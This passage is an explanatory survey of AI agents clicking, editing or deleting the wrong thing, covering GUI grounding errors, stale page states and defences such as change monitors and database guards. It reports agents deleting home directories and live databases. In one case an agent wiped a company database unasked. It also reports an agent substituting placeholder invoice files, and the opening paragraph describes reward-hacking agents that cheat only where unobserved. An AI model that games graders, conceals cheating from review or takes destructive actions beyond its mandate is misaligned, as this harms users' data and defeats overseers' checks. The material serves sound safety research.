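A second model can also review each submission, and it would probably reject a stored list of answers. But if its verdict affects the reward, an agent that aims at approval has two graders to satisfy, and it may stop cheating only where it expects a review. Højmark and colleagues worry that training against bad behaviour could have the same result, by teaching a model what gets rewarded in certain settings without changing its goal. They suggest repeating their swap test during training, since a sudden rise in the grader's influence might mean that the grader is rewarding something the developers didn't intend. Nobody has yet shown that this works as an early warning, and it could fail with models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

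## Agents that click, edit or delete the wrong thing

An agent can have the right goal, choose the right action, and still perform it on the wrong object. Suppose a user asks an agent to close a dialog box. The agent looks at a screenshot, decides to press the "Done" button, and sends the computer an instruction such as "click at (639, 438)". The agent chose its target by description, but the computer receives a pointer and clicks whatever is at that pixel.

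The agent may pick a pointer that never led to the button, or the pointer may lead to something else by the time the computer uses it. How easily this happens depends on how the agent names its target:

| Name | Example | How it can lead to the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates | (639, 438) | The page scrolls, shrinks or loads something new |
| Page-element identifier | Element 121 | The page replaces the element, or the list of elements omits it |
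| File path | C:\project\test | A folder on the path redirects to another folder |
| Database address | A line in a settings file | The address belongs to the live database, not a test copy |
| Description | "The Done button" | Something else looks similar or has the same label |

### The right button and the wrong pixel

Researchers call finding the place on the screen that a description refers to *graphical user interface (GUI) grounding*. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three open models with 7 billion parameters each, using 390 steps from recorded web tasks. Each step came with a direct instruction, such as "click on the Submit button", and a relational one, such as "click on the button above Email". A click counted as correct if it landed inside the target's outline.

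| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% |

UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with a lot of extra training on screens and clicks. That training made it better at finding a button by name but worse at finding one by position. GTA1 adds reinforcement learning that rewards correct clicks, and it finds buttons by position more accurately than Qwen2.5-VL does. Wang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages with a method that adjusts few parameters, but accuracy fell slightly on average.

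Shrinking the page to 70% of its size lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Some clicks landed where the target had been at full size, much as the robot arms reached for an object's old location.

In some of the failures, the model described the target correctly but selected the wrong place on the screen. Told to click "Notifications", one model correctly said the item was between "Privacy and data" and "Security and logins", then gave coordinates somewhere else. Asked for the link to the left of "Side effects", a model correctly named it as "Interactions" but clicked a link on the right.

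In other failures, the model chose something that looked like the target. It clicked the words "First Name" instead of the box below them, or mistook a pale button with faint text for a search box. A model can also confuse the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. Wang and colleagues didn't test any of the leading commercial models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

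*SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gave agents office tasks in Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, also missed a button. It had to select the item "Case" and press an arrow button labelled "Add", but it clicked the word "Add" instead of the arrow, and nothing happened. At the next step, its history listed the click, "Case" was highlighted, and it moved on as if the item had been added.

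When Dai and colleagues gave the same model a numbered list of the page's elements, it chose number 121, the right button. But the numbers come from a program that reads the page's code, and the standard version of that program had failed to list this button, so an agent relying on it couldn't have finished the task. Dai and colleagues had to adapt the program to Salesforce, and they doubt that one version could work for every website.

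Sometimes the model's coordinates are right and the software around it gets them wrong. Han (2026), in *WebFovea*, describes a web agent whose every click landed at three-quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner. The service that ran the model was shrinking each screenshot from 1920 × 1080 pixels to about 1440 × 810 before the model saw it. The model gave coordinates for the small picture, and the agent's software used them on the full-sized page. For example, a target at (284, 396) in the small picture was really at

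(4/3 × 284, 4/3 × 396) ≈ (379, 528).

The clue was that none of the 1,312 clicks had landed to the right of 1440 or below 810. The agent completed 20 of 24 tasks with the version that fixed this, up from 8. That version also included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the coordinate fix, because the missed clicks had kept the agent repeating itself until it ran out of steps.

### An advertisement over the link

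Correct coordinates can also go out of date. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes home page:

1. The page loads, and the agent takes a screenshot and decides to click an article.
2. While the model is still working out its next action, an advertisement loads over part of the page and covers the spot.
3. The agent clicks the coordinates it chose in step 1 and opens the advertisement.

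A person would notice the advertisement and wait or close it, but the agent takes several seconds to choose an action and doesn't look again before carrying it out.

Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, s_u the state when the action takes effect, and a the action. In the notation for binding, the error occurs when

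s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The second part matters most, because a page can change in many ways without affecting the click as long as the same article is still under the cursor.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. They sorted the changes into three types:

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
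| Layout | A subscription box appears over the "Enter" button | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy, with a limit of $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes act on page elements, so their actions still reach an element that has moved. If the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on something else. Midscene, one of the other seven, also reads the structure of the page, but it clicks by coordinates and failed like the agents that use only screenshots. For layout changes, how an agent specifies its target matters more than how it reads the page.

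With the ticket, the agent presses the button it meant to press, but the price that made pressing it a good idea has changed, so naming the element doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues let Bind return a value as well as an element, which covers the price. An expired password fits their formula less well, since the agent may submit the same password in the same box and only its validity has changed.

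Information an agent reads in one step can also go out of date before the agent uses it in a later step. For example, an agent might see that Tuesday at three is free on a calendar, then book a meeting after somebody else has taken the slot. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such sequences in 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on an earlier reading that could have gone out of date.

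The first of three defences rewrote the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later, but it reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second watched for risky pairs of tools, but it caught only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. The third fused two tools into one, so that they ran with almost no delay between them. With all three in place, the average gap between checking and acting fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, and the share of completed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%.

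That 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result. Fusing tools saves time because the model no longer reads the first result before the second tool runs, but this means someone has to decide in advance what the fused tool should do if the slot is taken.

### Deleted files and databases

A name can refer to something other than what the agent intended, even if nothing changes while the agent is thinking. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accidentally created a folder called "~" and later tried to remove it with the command `rm -rf ~`. In a command-line shell, the program that interprets typed commands, an unquoted ~ is shorthand for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory.

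In the best-known incident of this kind in 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. The agent wrote a script to clean up the old environment, according to the French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated *junctions*, which are Windows folders that redirect to other folders, as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. The script's paths looked like part of the testing environment but led to the developer's working files.

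The agent deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. It also damaged the local Git repository, which stores a project's earlier versions, so the developer couldn't recover the history from there. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported this account on 25 September, citing the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

In July, another developer lost a live database because an agent passed it to a tool as a temporary database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells the developer's Reddit post for a Russian security site. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, allowing the model to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

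The agent used a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of that structure. The command has a setting for the address of a *shadow database*, a scratch database that Prisma empties and rebuilds for the comparison. The agent entered the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied it and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of files. This affected all 22 tables, and two disappeared because they weren't in the old files. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

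In this case, the address led to the database it named. But the setting is in effect a description, "a database that nobody needs", and Prisma treated any address it received as matching that description.

A third case involves a name that was blank. The director of a project to record historical inscriptions in Bengaluru had asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache, the temporary files that it can recreate. According to The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, the agent wrote a command that would find each cache folder and pass its name to a second shell, which would delete the contents of

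`"$1"/*`

where `$1` stands for the folder's name. Because of the way the agent had used quotation marks, the first shell filled in `$1` before any folder had been found, and it had nothing to put there. That left `/*`, which means everything at the top level of the system. The robot that finds no pot by the window can at least report an error, but here an empty name resolved to nearly everything.

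Some deletions that look similar have a different cause. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, though the company recovered the data two days later. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had deleted the storage volume to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Mallett doesn't report how the agent identified the volume, so the agent may have confused that volume with another. But the agent's explanation describes a bad decision, which a more precise name wouldn't have prevented.

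Other reports describe the same sort of confusion. In *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, from Tom's Hardware, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, a collision between variables caused the deletion. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* describes the loss of about 240 GB to OpenAI's coding agent on a computer where several personal folders had been redirected to another drive, although that alone doesn't show that the redirection caused the loss.

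Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who lost data and, in some cases, from the agent's later explanation, which may be wrong. The mechanisms are easy to check, since anyone can test what a shell does with an unquoted ~. The reports can't show how common such losses are, because people rarely post about a cleanup that worked.

### Checking the page just before acting

The simplest fix for a changing page is to check for changes before acting. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor to an agent framework from OpenAI that had failed all 14 of their cases. The monitor starts when the agent looks at the page. It uses two built-in browser features, one that reports changes to the page's elements and text and one that reports changes in the elements' size. If the monitor has recorded no changes just before an action, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and alerts the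 user.

They ran every case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. The failure rate fell from 100% to zero. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change had made no measurable difference, because a warned agent still chooses an action from an old view of the page.

The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. It leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the action takes effect, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning. Suppose that a page changes at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is

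1 − e^(−t/60),

which is about 15% for 10 seconds and 0.2% for 0.13 seconds.

The check would interrupt the agent at the same 15% rate, whether or not the change mattered, which means about three interruptions in a 20-step task. The monitor ignores some cosmetic changes, such as background colours, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement anywhere on the page can still stop an action. Cancelling an action also leaves the task unfinished, so an agent that avoids submitting an expired password still needs a new one.

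A check for changes wouldn't have prevented the deletions, because the junctions, the database address and the meaning of ~ were the same before and after the agent decided.

### Stable handles

Operating systems had this problem long before AI agents. A program might check that a user is allowed to open the file at a certain path, then open the file at that path. Between the two steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to a different one, and the program would open that instead.

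The standard remedy is to resolve the name only once. The program first opens the file and receives a *handle*, a reference to that particular file, then uses the handle to both check and read it. If x = Bind(a, s_now) is the file, all later steps use x instead of looking up a again. An attacker can still change where the path leads, but the program no longer uses the path. The same method stops an agent from gaining by rewriting its reward function.

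The nearest equivalent on a web page is a reference to an element, which protected three of the ten agents from changes in layout. But a reference to the "Buy" button stays valid when the price goes up, so it doesn't reveal the change. A page may also replace an element with an identical new one, in which case the old reference stops working and the agent has to look again.

A handle also keeps referring to the wrong object if the program opened the wrong one. A cleanup script that had opened each junction and kept a handle to it would have held a stable reference to the developer's live files.

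### Version numbers and conditions

A database can combine the check with the action. Each record has a version number that goes up whenever the record is changed. An agent reads version 17, decides on an edit, and sends an instruction that means "make this change only if the version is still 17". The database does the comparison and the edit as a single operation, so no other change can happen between them.

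But not every change to a record makes an edit unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often such guards block harmless actions in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. One of their 16 operations makes a saved copy of some data the official one, which is allowed only if the copy has passed validation. Suppose the copy fails a new validation check while the agent is deciding, and its version goes from 17 to 18. The agent must not promote it. If somebody updates an audit field instead, the version also becomes 18, but promoting the copy is as safe as before.

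They compared three guards. A *global* guard blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A *version* guard blocks it if that record has changed. A *condition* guard ignores versions and checks the facts that make the action safe, such as whether the copy has passed validation and nobody has promoted it yet. The tests used a real database, with a second program making a change at the worst possible moment:

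| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe actions, out of all attempts | Safe outcomes, out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| Global | 100% | 0% | 29.0% |
| Version | 80% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Condition | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80% figure depends on the benchmark, where four out of five harmless changes touched the record itself. A version guard would block less on a system whose records rarely change for trivial reasons, and could do worse on a busy one. In a separate test with 16 programs constantly writing to the database, most of them harmlessly, agents safely completed 77.8% of attempts with the condition guard, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global one.

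It also matters whether the model or the surrounding software records the version number. When three small language models had to write it into their own requests, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the software recorded the version as it served the reading. In 43.7% of its requests, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had been given. If a model is given version 17 but writes 18, and a failed validation then moves the record to 18, the numbers match and the guard lets the edit through.

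The condition guard can only check conditions that somebody has thought of, so it doesn't always beat the version guard. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their condition guard didn't cover, such as an expired approval or a new password rotation already under way. The condition guard let all five through. The version guard stopped three because they changed the record, even though it had no rule identifying them as dangerous.

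One of the two dangers that got past every guard involved a file that was safe to delete only if nothing else used it. The file's uses were listed in a different table, so a new use didn't change the file's own record. Checking that table before deleting worked if the new use was already listed, but failed in all 100 trials where another program was adding the use at the same moment. Making both programs lock the file's record first, so that they took turns, stopped every unsafe deletion and added about a fifth of a millisecond. This works only if every program that might start using the file also locks the record first.

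For an ordinary edit, a condition guard seems the better choice, since blocking four out of five harmless changes would soon make an agent useless. For a deletion that nobody can undo, it makes sense to use both guards, because a missing condition can lead to lost data, while a false alarm only means checking the record again.

What the agent did after being blocked depended on the information it received. When it was told only that the version had changed, and was given another possibly outdated reading, it attempted the same unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. This fell to 1.6% when it was told which condition had failed and given the current value.

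### Confirming what a name refers to

The deletions call for a different check, which asks whether the thing a name leads to fits the description that the agent had in mind. If D is that description, the action should go ahead only when

D(Bind(a, s)) is true

at the moment of acting. Before deleting anything, the cleanup script could have worked out where each path really led and skipped anything outside the testing environment. Prisma could refuse a shadow database that already contains users and reviews. The command that cleared the cache could have stopped when the folder's name was blank.

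Jiang and colleagues suggest building something like this into browsers. An agent would send its click with a few facts about the intended target, such as its identity, position and important attributes. The browser would compare them with what was there, and click only if they matched. Browsers don't yet offer this to agents.

An agent can also check its work afterwards. In the Salesforce task, Agent-S2.5 also missed the "Add" button, but it then looked at the list, saw that "Case" hadn't moved, and tried again until it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues point out that this check needs another call to a model, which takes time and can give a wrong answer. Checking afterwards also doesn't help with a deletion unless there is a backup.

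The description has to specify the right features. The agent that replaced lost invoices with placeholder files of the same names would have passed any check of the names alone, so a useful check would have required opening the files.

Limiting an agent's access works even when nobody has foreseen the mistake. Antipov recommends a separate database for testing, read-only permission by default, a trial run before any destructive command, and human approval for commands that delete data. If the agent has no password for the live database, giving the live address by mistake produces an error message.

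Asking a person to approve an action helps only if the request shows what the name resolves to. A developer who saw "Delete the old testing environment?" would have had good reason to say yes, but would have refused if the request had read "Delete 48,218 files, including your live project?"
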